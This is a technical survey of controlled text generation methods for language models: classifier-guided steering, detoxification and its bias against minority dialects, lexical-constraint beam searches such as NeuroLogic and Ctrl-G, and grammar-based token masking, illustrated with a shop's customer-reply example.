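DExperts did best in its own paper, where Liu and colleagues reported 95.4 percent success at controlling sentiment on one set of neutral prompts. Lorandi and Belz got 50.5 percent, about what random text would score with two possible targets. A score this close to chance could mean that the steering had no effect in the new run, perhaps because of a fault in the setup, so it is weak evidence against the method itself. Across the eight results that Lorandi and Belz could compare with the original papers, the old and new scores had a correlation of only 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

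GeDi's large lead on topic also calls for some caution, because its topic guide and all three topic classifiers were trained on the same collection of news articles, AG News. The classifiers may have scored text higher for resembling those articles as well as for being on the right topic.

Controlling two attributes at once was harder. PPLM produced the wanted sentiment in 59.7 percent of texts and the wanted topic in 86.6 percent, but both in only 51.9 percent. Earlier papers usually reported the average of the two separate scores, which here would be 73 percent.

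*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GeDi and DExperts on a somewhat newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The target was one of three reading levels or one of three degrees of politeness, and GPT-4o judged whether each text matched it.

| Method | Reading level (% correct) | Politeness (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 37.1 | 56.7 |
| GeDi | 39.0 | 22.1 |
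| DExperts | 35.1 | 68.8 |
| Bonus for typical tokens | 84.5 | 77.2 |

The last row is their own method, which has no trained classifier. It counts which tokens are unusually common in texts of the wanted kind. At each step it gives a fixed bonus to the most typical of the tokens that are already likely under the language model. For reading level, the best bonus multiplied a token's probability by about 4.5 before rescaling. Yang and Klein had tried a cruder version that gave a bonus to every word on a topic list, whether or not it fitted the context, and the model often repeated the listed words. Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens may explain much of the difference.

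The Llama 3.1 model was the base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions, so the requests in the prompt were at a disadvantage. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025), another recent comparison, ran GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, still lists classifier guidance as one of the two main kinds of guided decoding, but none of these comparisons applied it to a chat model, so they don't show how much it would add to a plain request to a model from 2026. LLaMa2, a model from 2023, nearly matched GeDi on sentiment from a request alone, so the shop should start with a request and measure how often it fails before building a classifier.

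### Classifier scores and human judgement

All these scores depend on what the judging classifier counts as positive, polite or toxic. *Plug and Play Language Models* reports both human and automatic judgements of the same sentiment experiment, and the two can differ widely.

| System | Wanted sentiment according to people (%) | According to a separate classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 19.3 | 52.2 |
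| PPLM, picking the best of several texts | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| CTRL | 76.7 | 96.6 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned to be positive | 13.3 | 77.8 |

Some of the gap arises because the classifier had to label even neutral texts positive or negative, and so would often match the target by chance, while the human judges could say that a text had neither sentiment. That doesn't explain the last row, where the classifier detected the wanted sentiment in the fine-tuned model's text almost as often as in PPLM's, but people found it less often than in ordinary GPT-2 text.

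In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to make a model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic: PPLM, removing toxic documents from the training data, and generating up to four texts and keeping one that a classifier rated as harmless. They scored the output with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. With the ordinary model, 44 percent of harmless prompts led to at least one text that scored as toxic in 25 attempts. PPLM reduced this to 25 percent, and all three methods together reduced it to 1 percent.

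Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic on average, but after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Many of these false alarms mentioned minorities. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2 percent of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of toxic texts and 2 percent of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 90 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones, so one-sixth of its flags are wrong. If steering reduces the number of toxic texts to 10, it flags 9 toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Pushing the score down further then mostly removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

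Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how much detoxification worsens a model's predictions of three kinds of text: harmless tweets in African-American English, harmless tweets that mention minorities, and tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. They used perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse. A model that gives each actual next token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. As they made GeDi's steering stronger, that ratio rose to almost 400.

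They traced the problem to the labelled data. People who label comments often misjudge African-American English as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and the names of these groups with toxicity. Steering a model away from toxicity then also steers it away from that dialect and those names. In a human evaluation, all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. Some of the general loss of quality probably occurred because the classifiers had learned from online comments, while the test used tweets.

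A few months later, results from Welbl and colleagues largely supported this. Filtering the training data with a toxicity classifier made their model worse at predicting all the texts they tested, especially African-American English and texts about women and ethnic minorities. When they used tweets as prompts, Perspective API classified output as toxic more often after prompts in African-American English (22 percent) than after the others (14 percent), even in the filtered model. However, human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both.

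They also proved that this kind of harm may barely affect perplexity. Suppose a filter on finished texts blocks nine out of ten texts about women. On such a text of n tokens, the model's loss per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, can rise by at most ln(10)/n. For 100 tokens that is 0.023, an increase in perplexity of about 2 percent. So although a large gap in perplexity between groups is evidence of harm, the filter may be unfair even when the gap is small. The shop would do better to have people read and compare steered and unsteered replies to customers who write in different ways.

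### Signs of too much steering

Repetition is one of the easiest signs to spot. In Yang and Klein's topic experiment, human judges rated text generated with a fixed bonus for listed words at 2.50 out of 5 for fluency, compared with about 4.2 for FUDGE. With the bonus, the share of distinct word pairs fell to 0.42, from 0.78 in unsteered text. Perplexity under another language model was still slightly lower than for ordinary GPT-2 output, because a word that has already come up several times is easy to predict again. Anyone who measures fluency by perplexity should also count distinct words or phrases.

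In other cases steering raises perplexity. Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 25 for unsteered GPT-2 text and 60 for text that GeDi had steered away from toxicity. DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, with a perplexity of 32, so stronger control doesn't always make text less fluent.

Steering can also give text the right attribute but lose its meaning. Yang and Klein tested this with translations from informal Spanish into formal English. One system translated each sentence and then rewrote it with a model trained on formal text. A classifier gave its output an average formality of 0.97, up from 0.41 for the plain translation, but its score for agreement with human translations fell from 22.0 to 9.6. FUDGE raised formality only to 0.48 but kept agreement at 22.2. If the shop compared only formality scores, it would choose the first system despite its less accurate translations.

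An early version of the toxicity guide built by Krause and colleagues sometimes ended text in the middle of a sentence. A text that continued could still become toxic, so the estimated chance that it was harmless was highest if it ended at once. Krause and colleagues fixed this by having the guide start from the assumption that the text was harmless. A sudden drop in reply length is therefore worth checking for, as are changes of subject and, for the shop, changes in what the replies promise. The simplest way to find such problems is to raise the weight in small steps on the same set of prompts, and to judge the results with both people and a classifier that was not used for steering.

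### Why no weight gives a guarantee

A higher weight makes unfriendly replies less likely, but no finite weight can be expected to rule them out, because the classifier's estimates and the model's own probabilities are normally above zero. In the refund example, a weight of 10 reduces the probability of "cannot" to about one in 1.4 billion.

Even if the decoder could never choose "cannot", the reply could still turn out unfriendly. With a very high weight, the decoder chooses "gladly" almost every time, but the classifier estimates only a 0.9 probability that a reply beginning this way will be friendly. If that estimate is right, one in ten such replies would be unfriendly if the steering stopped there. Later steps can improve those odds, but each relies on another estimate that may be wrong. A higher weight also makes the text depend more on the classifier's mistakes, because the language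 model's probabilities count for less. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute, because its classifier is only approximate and it considers only 200 tokens, which might all lead to failure.

No unacceptable text could be completed, at any positive weight, if the classifier gave exactly zero to every token after which no acceptable text was possible, zero to the end token unless the text so far was acceptable, and a positive number to everything else. Such a classifier would work as a token mask, and it would have to judge every prefix correctly.

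For tone or toxicity, it is hard to define a correct judgement of every prefix. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text for toxicity, and the raters' agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program can, however, check metre and rhyme word by word. Yang and Klein note that Hafez, an earlier poetry system that rejects any word that would break the pattern, could complete every couplet correctly, while FUDGE succeeded with 44 percent.

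## Making required words and phrases appear

A lexical constraint requires the output to contain certain words or phrases, in any position. For example, a shop may want every reply to include the order number, or a client may insist that translators use its own term for a product.

### Why ordinary decoding misses required words

Beam search keeps the most likely partial texts at each step, regardless of which words the finished text needs. A required word is often less likely than its alternatives, so the search soon discards texts that contain it. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, picked random words from human translations and found only about 18 percent of them in their system's output. When they forced such words into the output, the translations agreed better with the human ones, but the system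 gave them a lower probability.

To make a required word appear, a token mask can do little more than block the end token until the word has been written. The model may therefore keep writing without the word until there is only just enough room left for it. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) used a masking library called guidance to generate a sentence that had to end with "in the park". The result ended with "an heavily secured.in the park". A mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, so it didn't steer the earlier words toward the required ending.

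### Grid beam search

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, keep a separate beam for each number of required tokens that a text already contains. The beams form a grid, with one column for each step and one row for each number. A text can enter a beam in three ways:

1. It takes an ordinary next token from the model and stays in its row.
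2. It takes the first token of a required word that is still missing and moves up a row.
3. If it is partway through a required word or phrase, it takes the next token of that phrase and moves up a row.

Each beam keeps its own k most likely texts, so a text with a required word no longer competes with more likely texts that have none. Only texts in the top row can finish.

Suppose a reply must contain "refund" and "Friday", each of them a single token, and so far it reads "Your". The next token is "money" with probability 0.6 or "refund" with 0.3. After either, "arrives" has probability 0.5, and after that "soon" has 0.6 and "Friday" 0.2. Anywhere else, a required word has a probability of 0.002, and no other token is likely enough to matter. With one text per beam, the grid fills up like this:

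| Required words so far | After one token | After two tokens | After three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | Your refund Friday (0.0006) | Your refund arrives Friday (0.03) |
| 1 | Your refund (0.30) | Your refund arrives (0.15) | Your refund arrives soon (0.09) |
| 0 | Your money (0.60) | Your money arrives (0.30) | Your money arrives soon (0.18) |

After three tokens, the top row holds a sensible sentence with both words. Ordinary beam search with a beam size of two would keep only the two texts that end in "soon".

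Hokamp and Liu tested the search by translating software texts from English, using a list of technical terms that a program had extracted from earlier translations. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with a human one.

| | German | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required terms | 26.2 | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| Terms simply put in front of the translation | 26.4 | 34.5 | 20.4 |
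| Grid beam search | 28.0 | 35.1 | 29.2 |

BLEU gives credit for a term even if it is in the wrong place, so the middle row shows how much of the gain comes from the term merely being there. Its presence accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement in French but little more than a third in Portuguese. These results, like those of Post and Vilar, are now mainly of historical interest because they come from translation systems much weaker than today's models.

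### Sharing a single beam

Grid beam search becomes slower with every required token, since each one adds another beam. Post and Vilar's method, dynamic beam allocation, uses one beam of fixed size and divides its places among texts grouped by how many required tokens they contain. At each step, the candidates are the most likely continuations overall, the most likely continuation of each text, and every extension of a text by one required token it still lacks. If a group has too few candidates to fill its places, the spare places go to neighbouring groups. In the refund example, a beam of three would give each group one place. No text can contain both words after one token, so at first the place for a text with both would go to a second text with one required word.

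Instead of a grid, constrained beam search keeps a separate beam for every possible combination of required words. This table shows how many partial texts the model must extend at each step if each beam holds ten texts and every required word is one token.

| Required words | Dynamic beam allocation | Grid beam search | Constrained beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 320 |
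| 10 | 10 | 110 | 10,240 |

Post and Vilar's method took about 0.6 seconds per sentence with a beam of ten, however many words they required, which was roughly three times as long as ordinary beam search. Saving time this way lowers translation quality when the beam is small, because few texts remain in each group. With a beam of five and four random words required from the human translation, every word appeared, but BLEU fell below its level without any required words.

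### Easy words first

In the middle row of the example, "Your refund arrives soon" (0.09) beat "Your money arrives Friday" (0.06). The two texts compete because each contains one required word, but each still needs a different word, and one may be much harder to add than the other. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, show that this competition leads grid beam search to use common required words early and leave rare ones for the end of the text, where they may fit badly.

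They correct this by multiplying each text's probability by the typical probability of the words it still needs. Suppose "Friday" and "refund" are both required, and their typical probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001. A text with "Friday" has a probability of 0.010 so far, and a text with "refund" has 0.004. Grid beam search ranks the first higher. With the missing words included, the first scores 0.010 × 0.001 = 0.00001 and the second 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004, so the corrected search ranks the second higher.

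Papay and Klinger required five random words in one-sentence stories from a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Grid beam search took 21 seconds per story, the corrected version 22 and constrained beam search 47. Compared with stories from plain grid beam search, the corrected version's stories were typically 1.4 times as probable under the model, and those from constrained beam search 11 times as probable. The extra beams thus still yield more probable stories when only a few words are required. With Llama 3.1 8B and a choice of inflected forms for each word, both grid versions took around three and a half minutes per text.

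### NeuroLogic: combinations of words

Often a requirement isn't a plain list. The shop might accept "refund", "refunds" or "refunded", insist on "Friday" and ban "guarantee". Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, let users write this as a logical formula:

(refund ∨ refunds ∨ refunded) ∧ Friday ∧ ¬guarantee

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The parts joined by ∧ are called clauses. A program tracks whether each clause is met as the text grows. A clause that requires a word can be unmet at first, but it stays met once the word appears. The text obeys a ban until the banned word appears, and the violation is then permanent.

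At each step the search discards texts that have permanently broken a clause, are too unlikely, or meet too few clauses. It then groups the rest by which clauses they have permanently met, and fills the beam by taking the best text from each group in turn. A text with "Friday" and a text with "refund" are in different groups, so the one with the easier word doesn't automatically displace the other. The score includes a bonus for a partly written phrase, so "apple" counts as half of "apple tree". Since the beam has a fixed size, the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of clauses.

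Lu and colleagues tested this on CommonGen, a benchmark in which a system gets a few everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and has to use them all in a plausible sentence. Every method in the table ran on the same version of GPT-2, fine-tuned for the task.

| Method | Required words present (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 82.2 | 24.7 |
| Grid beam search | 97.2 | 16.8 |
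| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.4 | 18.6 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7 | 26.7 |

The two older methods included the required words but produced worse sentences than ordinary beam search. NeuroLogic improved both word coverage and sentence quality. It doesn't guarantee that every word appears, because it returns the best text among those that meet the most clauses, and even those texts may not meet all of them. Some of the missing 2.3 percent may be measurement error, since the evaluation reduced each word to its dictionary form before looking for it. Grid beam search also fell short of 100 percent, although it is designed to finish only texts that contain every required word.

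In a test with recipes, NeuroLogic raised the share of given ingredients that appeared from 86.5 to 95.8 percent. It also had to exclude all other ingredients, and the number of extra ingredients fell from about 14 to 0.6 for every 100 given.

A later version of NeuroLogic, presented in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021), looks ahead before choosing the next word. In the paper's example, "snow" is required and the next word could be "summer" or "winter". "Summer" is more likely at that point, but "snow" is more likely to follow "winter". For each candidate, the search has the model write a few more tokens, checks how probable the missing words become along the way, and adds this to the candidate's score. In the paper's tests, looking five to seven tokens ahead worked best, and looking further made the results worse. On a three-point scale, human raters gave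 grid beam search 2.01 overall, the original NeuroLogic 2.50 and the lookahead version about 2.6. Looking ahead requires additional model runs at every step.

### Ctrl-G: calculating the chance of success

Looking ahead along one or a few continuations gives a rough idea of whether a word will still appear. The exact chance would be a sum over all possible continuations, which is far too many for a language model. Zhang and colleagues get around this in their system, Ctrl-G, by calculating the chance with a simpler model:

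p(v | prefix, α) ∝ p(v | prefix) · q(α | prefix, v)

This is the classifier guidance formula, with the classifier's estimate replaced by q, the simpler model's estimate of how likely the finished text is to meet requirement α.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At each position it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the state alone determines the probabilities of the token there and of the next state. The earlier text affects the future only through the current state, so a program can work backwards from the end of the text. Let S(z, s, r) be the chance of success with r tokens left, where z is the hidden state and s records which required words have appeared. (The record s is the state of a finite automaton.) Then

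S(z, s, r) = Σ p(z′ | z) · Σ p(v | z′) · S(z′, s′, r − 1)

where the sums run over the next states z′ and the tokens v, and s′ is the record after v. With no tokens left, S is 1 if all the words are present and 0 if not.

Suppose the required word "refund" has not yet appeared and there are only two hidden states, with no switching between them. "Refund" has a probability of 0.2 at each position in the "money" state and 0.01 in the "delivery" state. With 50 tokens left, the chance that it will still appear is almost 100 percent in the money state and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 percent, in the delivery state. With five left, the chances are 67 and 5 percent. The steering therefore grows stronger as space runs out, favoring a token that leads to the money state by about 2.5 to 1 with 50 tokens left and 14 to 1 with five left.

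Before using Ctrl-G, developers have to sample text from the language model and train the hidden Markov model to imitate it. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues used 5 million samples and built a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion parameters. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, list this preparation as a drawback, along with the method's restriction to requirements that a finite automaton can express. However, developers do the preparation only once per language model. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes using Ctrl-G in training models to reason, with one hidden Markov model for all the requirements.

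Ctrl-G's time per token grows with the size of its automaton. If the words may come in any order, the automaton has to track which of them have appeared, so each added word can double its size. Ctrl-G therefore has the same growth in computation that makes constrained beam search slow, but the extra computation is in the simpler model rather than the language model.

On CommonGen, every sentence from Ctrl-G contained all the required words, compared with 47 percent of sentences from FUDGE, which steers generation with a classifier. Ctrl-G's BLEU score was 31.5, against 28.2 for NeuroLogic with lookahead.

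### When a word is certain to appear

Grid beam search, dynamic beam allocation and Ctrl-G can guarantee the required words if the decoder blocks the end token until every word is present and reserves enough of the length limit for those still missing. If a reply may have 200 tokens including the end token, and the missing words take five, the decoder has to start on them by the 195th token. Hokamp and Liu's grid beam search reserves this space by abandoning the lower rows of the grid as the limit approaches. In Ctrl-G, the estimate q becomes zero for any token after which the words no longer fit. An inaccurate hidden Markov model can make the text clumsy, but it can't cause a word to be left out as long as q is zero only in those cases.

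The guarantee depends on the length limit the decoder used. If the shop's software decodes with a limit of 300 tokens and another program cuts the reply off at 200, the order number may be lost.

### Asking a current model instead

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G on the 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4, which got its instructions in the prompt. The task was to continue a story using one to three given phrases. GPT-4 included them all in 56 percent of cases and Ctrl-G in every case. People rated GPT-4's writing higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98. But 89 percent of Ctrl-G's texts included all the phrases and read acceptably, compared with 56 percent of GPT-4's. Zhang and colleagues drew 128 texts from each system for each story and kept the most probable one. If they had kept one that contained the phrases, GPT-4 would probably have done much better.

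Newer models also follow such requests more often. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o included the required keywords 98 percent of the time when that was its only instruction, and avoided forbidden ones 95 percent of the time. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B avoided forbidden keywords in 82 percent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in more than 99 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

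None of these tests compares a current model given a prompt with one of the searches described here. The closest is *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), which tests five kinds of requirement for whole paragraphs. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters met them 38 percent of the time on average by itself and 69 percent with steering during decoding. GPT-4o met them 80 percent of the time from a prompt alone, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 met them 95 percent of the time.

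According to Papay and Klinger, a prompt is often enough if the model understands language well, the instructions are simple and an occasional failure is acceptable. The shop can also check each reply with a program and ask again if the order number is missing. If 2 percent of replies lack it and the failures are independent, all three of three attempts will fail in 8 cases out of a million. The true figure would be higher because failures on the same prompt tend to have the same cause. A search during decoding makes more sense for a small model that often leaves out required words, if the shop can access its next-token probabilities.

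### How a required word can go wrong

Requiring a word that doesn't suit the content produces awkward sentences. Post and Vilar had their system translate a German sentence saying that someone was reportedly a high-ranking member from Berlin. When they required the word "weak", the output was "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin." When they required "Hamburg", the system replaced Berlin with it and produced "One should have been a high-ranking member from Hamburg." The second error is more dangerous because the sentence reads no worse than the system's normal output and would pass a check for the required word.

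A sharp fall in the model's probability can be a sign of a forced word, but an unreliable one. The average log-probability per word was −0.22 with no required words, −1.17 with "Hamburg" and −1.43 with "weak". Requiring "is said to" corrected a mistake in the translation but still lowered the average to −0.55. The lowest score, −1.99, was for a sensible sentence with three required phrases.

Grammar suffers if the search requires a form of a word that doesn't fit the sentence. The usual remedy is to list all the inflected forms as alternatives, as in the formula for "refund" above. Even then, the words may end up in the wrong roles. Given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run" to use in a sentence, grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape." NeuroLogic with lookahead produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth."

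Lu and colleagues used NeuroLogic to give people the correct gender in German translations by requiring one form of a noun and banning the other. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 91.0 percent when a program inferred each person's gender from the English text, and to 95.0 percent when the correct gender was supplied. If the program infers the wrong gender, the search still requires the wrong form.

A sentence can also contain the required word and say the opposite of what the user wanted. If the shop requires "refund" so that customers learn they will get their money back, "We cannot offer you a refund" passes the test. So does "This item is non-refundable" if the test doesn't check where the word begins and ends. Requiring a longer phrase helps. In an experiment with hotel information, Lu and colleagues required the whole phrase "doesn't accept credit cards" for a hotel that takes none, because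 "credit cards" alone could appear in a sentence saying the hotel accepts them. But a longer phrase can still appear in the wrong context, as "your refund is on its way" does in "We will write to you once your refund is on its way."

Requiring the order number is safer, because a reply rarely negates it, but the model can still put it beside the wrong product. If the number doesn't have to be part of a sentence, the shop's software can print it above the message so that the model doesn't have to generate it.

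## Turning a pattern, schema or grammar into a token mask

A token mask can enforce any rule that a program can check quickly on an unfinished text, such as the shop's rule that replies must be JSON documents with three fields. If the shop adds a field for refunds, it may also want every amount to look like `12` or `12.50`. To enforce rules like these, the software that runs the model repeats five steps:

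1. The model reads the prompt and the prefix and computes the next-token distribution.
2. A checker finds every token that leaves a viable prefix, one that can still become a permitted output. It allows the end token only if the text so far is already a permitted output.
3. The decoder gives all other tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest.
4. The decoder chooses a token from the new distribution.
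5. The checker reads the chosen token and updates its record of the text so far.

In step 3, most decoders set the scores of the masked tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into probabilities of exactly zero. The loop requires the model's next-token distribution, so the shop has to either run the model itself or have the provider run the loop.

### A pattern as a finite automaton

A regular expression is a compact way to write a pattern of characters. The pattern for refund amounts is `\d+(\.\d\d)?`, where `\d` stands for any digit, the plus sign means "one or more", `\.` is a point, and the question mark makes the part in brackets optional. Every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads text one character at a time. The automaton for this pattern needs five states. A dash means that no permitted amount continues with that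 character.

| State | Text so far | After a digit | After a point | Can the amount end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | State 1 | – | No |
| 1 | One or more digits | State 1 | State 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Digits and a point | State 3 | – | No |
| 3 | Digits, a point and one decimal | State 4 | – | No |
| 4 | Digits, a point and two decimals | – | – | Yes |

To find the mask, the checker starts from the current state and runs the automaton over the characters of each token. It masks the token if the automaton reaches a dash. Suppose the model's whole vocabulary consists of `1`, `12`, `5`, `0`, `.`, `.50`, `a` and the end token. The masks are then:

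| State | `1`, `5`, `0` | `12` | `.` | `.50` | `a` | End token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allowed | allowed | masked | masked | masked | masked |
| 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | masked | allowed |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | masked | masked | masked | masked |
| 3 | allowed | masked | masked | masked | masked | masked |
| 4 | masked | masked | masked | masked | masked | allowed |

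The mask allows the token `12` after `5.`, where it supplies both decimal digits to make `5.12`. After `5.1`, there is room for only one more digit. The automaton can read the 1 of `12` but not the 2, so the checker masks the token.

Now suppose the text so far is `12.5`. The model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the end token, 0.30 to `0`, 0.06 to `5`, 0.02 to `1`, and 0.02 to all other tokens combined. The mask allows only the three single digits. Their total probability, the feasible mass, is 0.38, so rescaling gives `0` a probability of 0.79, `5` 0.16 and `1` 0.05. Without the mask, the model would probably have stopped at `12.5`, which is a normal way to write the number but doesn't match the shop's pattern.

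Some automata also have states that cannot lead to a permitted text. If amounts needed two decimals and could have at most five characters, `123` would lead to such a state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls these states "dead" and all others "live". The checker should allow only tokens that lead to a live state.

### Computing the masks in advance

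Testing every token at every step is slow, because a vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens. It is slower still if the checker rereads the whole output each time, as the Guidance library did in 2023. In *GRID*, Arjmandi (2026) timed a version from July 2023 and found that the delay per token grew by more than a millisecond with each token already written. The program took 15 minutes for 873 tokens.

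Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, avoid both problems by computing a table before generation starts. For each token, their program runs the automaton from every state that can read the token's first character. If the automaton reaches the end of the token, the program adds the token to the starting state's list. The refund pattern, with five states and seven tokens, needs at most 35 such checks. A pattern with 100 states and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs up to 12.8 million, but the program runs them only once. During generation, the checker tracks the current state and looks up its list, which takes the same time on average however large the vocabulary is. This method became the basis of Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding.

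One of their examples also shows that a pattern can't ensure a correct answer. They asked a small version of GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, the model wrote that it was "about 1895 in Mille Medad, near Paris". With a pattern that accepts only 19 followed by two more digits, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Nested structure needs a stack

A finite automaton can't check that brackets match if they can nest to any depth. Suppose an automaton has 100 states. A text can open with 0 to 100 brackets, which is 101 possible counts, so at least two counts leave the automaton in the same state. If the same closing brackets then follow both, the automaton accepts both texts or rejects both, even though the brackets match in at most one of them. It therefore gives the wrong answer for one text when the closing brackets match the other.

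A context-free grammar can describe such nesting, because its rules can refer to each other and to themselves. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, use sums with brackets as their example. In words, their grammar has two rules:

sum → value | value + sum

value → number | ( sum )

The vertical bar means "or". A sum can contain a value that contains another sum, so `1`, `1+2` and `(1+2)+3` all follow the rules.

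The checker for such a grammar is a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, a list it can change only at one end. The checker adds each opening bracket it reads to the stack and removes it when it reads the matching closing bracket. The sum can end only when the stack is empty.

| Text so far | Stack | `+` | `)` | `))` | End token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | empty | allowed | masked | masked | allowed |
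| `(1` | one bracket | allowed | allowed | masked | masked |
| `((1` | two brackets | allowed | allowed | allowed | masked |
| `(1)` | empty | allowed | masked | masked | allowed |

The first three texts all end in a number, and only the stack determines how many brackets may close.

JSON has the same kind of nesting, because an object can contain a list of further objects. The shop's document has three fields and a fixed depth, so a finite automaton would be enough for it. An engine (a program that computes masks) can handle both cases by first translating the JSON Schema into a grammar. For the shop, one rule would spell out the braces, field names and commas, another would list the products in stock, and a third would define a date as digits and hyphens in the right places. Bhat and colleagues give a similar example with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. Without a mask,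 the model writes `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`, which another program would reject for its missing quotation marks and extra comma. With the mask, it writes `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}`.

### Grammars for language tasks

Early work on constrained decoding mostly dealt with program code or with one task at a time. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, showed that grammars could also describe the output of many tasks in language analysis, and wrote them for 14. They tested three of these on models that had seen only a few examples in the prompt:

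- Information extraction: the model lists the facts in a text, each as a subject, a relation and an object. The grammar permits only the names of 2.7 million entities and 888 relations from the database Wikidata.
- Entity disambiguation: the model decides which entity a word refers to, for example that "DC" in a sentence about electricity means direct current. The grammar permits only the candidates for that word.
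- Constituency parsing: the model divides a sentence into nested phrases. The grammar makes it use every word in order and close every bracket.

The models did substantially better with the grammars than without them, and in some cases they beat models fine-tuned for the task. The grammars help because a mask can, for example, restrict the output to the 2.7 million database names, which are too many to list in a prompt.

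For 13 of the 14 tasks, the grammar depends on the input, so the program has to build a new one for each text. The shop would have to do the same to limit the `product` field to items the customer had ordered. Geng and colleagues also note that a parse tree can satisfy their grammar and still be wrong.

### When tokens and grammar units don't line up

A programming language's grammar is usually written in terms of terminals, which are whole units such as numbers, names and keywords. A lexer groups characters into terminals, and a parser applies the grammar's rules to them. A model's tokens often have different boundaries from terminals. For example, the token `tru` is only part of the terminal `true`, and the token `}]` contains two terminals.

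Arjmandi gives an example in SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose the user may read only the tables `employees`, `employees_public` and `orders`, and the model has written `select * from emplo`. The checker allows `yees`, which completes a permitted name, and `y`, which continues one. It masks `yer` because no permitted name starts with "employer". The token `yees where` completes the name and begins the next part of the query, so the checker must also check whether the grammar permits `where` there.

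Geng and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by splitting the grammar's text into tokens in advance. But the same text can often be split in several ways. Three opening square brackets might be one, two or three tokens, and a grammar written for one split would reject the others. The researchers put spaces between the brackets to force a single split, and acknowledged that this fix was not principled.

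The lexer adds another difficulty because it normally makes each terminal as long as possible. After it reads `1`, the number may still be incomplete, since the next character could be another digit. The checker must therefore track the unfinished terminal as well as the parser's position and the stack.

### GreatGramma: grouping tokens by their effect

Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, present GreatGramma, which does most of this work before generation. For every lexer state and every token, it records which terminals the token would complete and which terminal could come next. It then groups the tokens that lead to the same sequence. After the text `1`, some of the groups look like this:

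| Tokens | Terminals they lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `1`, `2`, `12` | number | always allowed |
| `+`, `1+` | number, plus | always allowed |
| `)` | number, closing bracket | depends on the stack |
| a space followed by `1` | number, number | always masked |

The program can settle most groups in advance. If the parser can read a sequence with an empty stack, it can read it with any stack, because items further down don't affect the result. If the parser fails even when it ignores the stack, it will fail with every stack. The program can't settle the remaining groups in advance because they depend on what the stack contains.

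During generation, GreatGramma starts with the tokens that are always allowed in the current state. It then tests each stack-dependent sequence once against the actual stack and, if the parser can read the sequence, adds all the tokens grouped under it. One test can therefore determine whether thousands of tokens are allowed. Arjmandi's engine, GRID, also groups tokens by their effect, which cut the checks per step from about 25,000 to about 150 for an SQL grammar.

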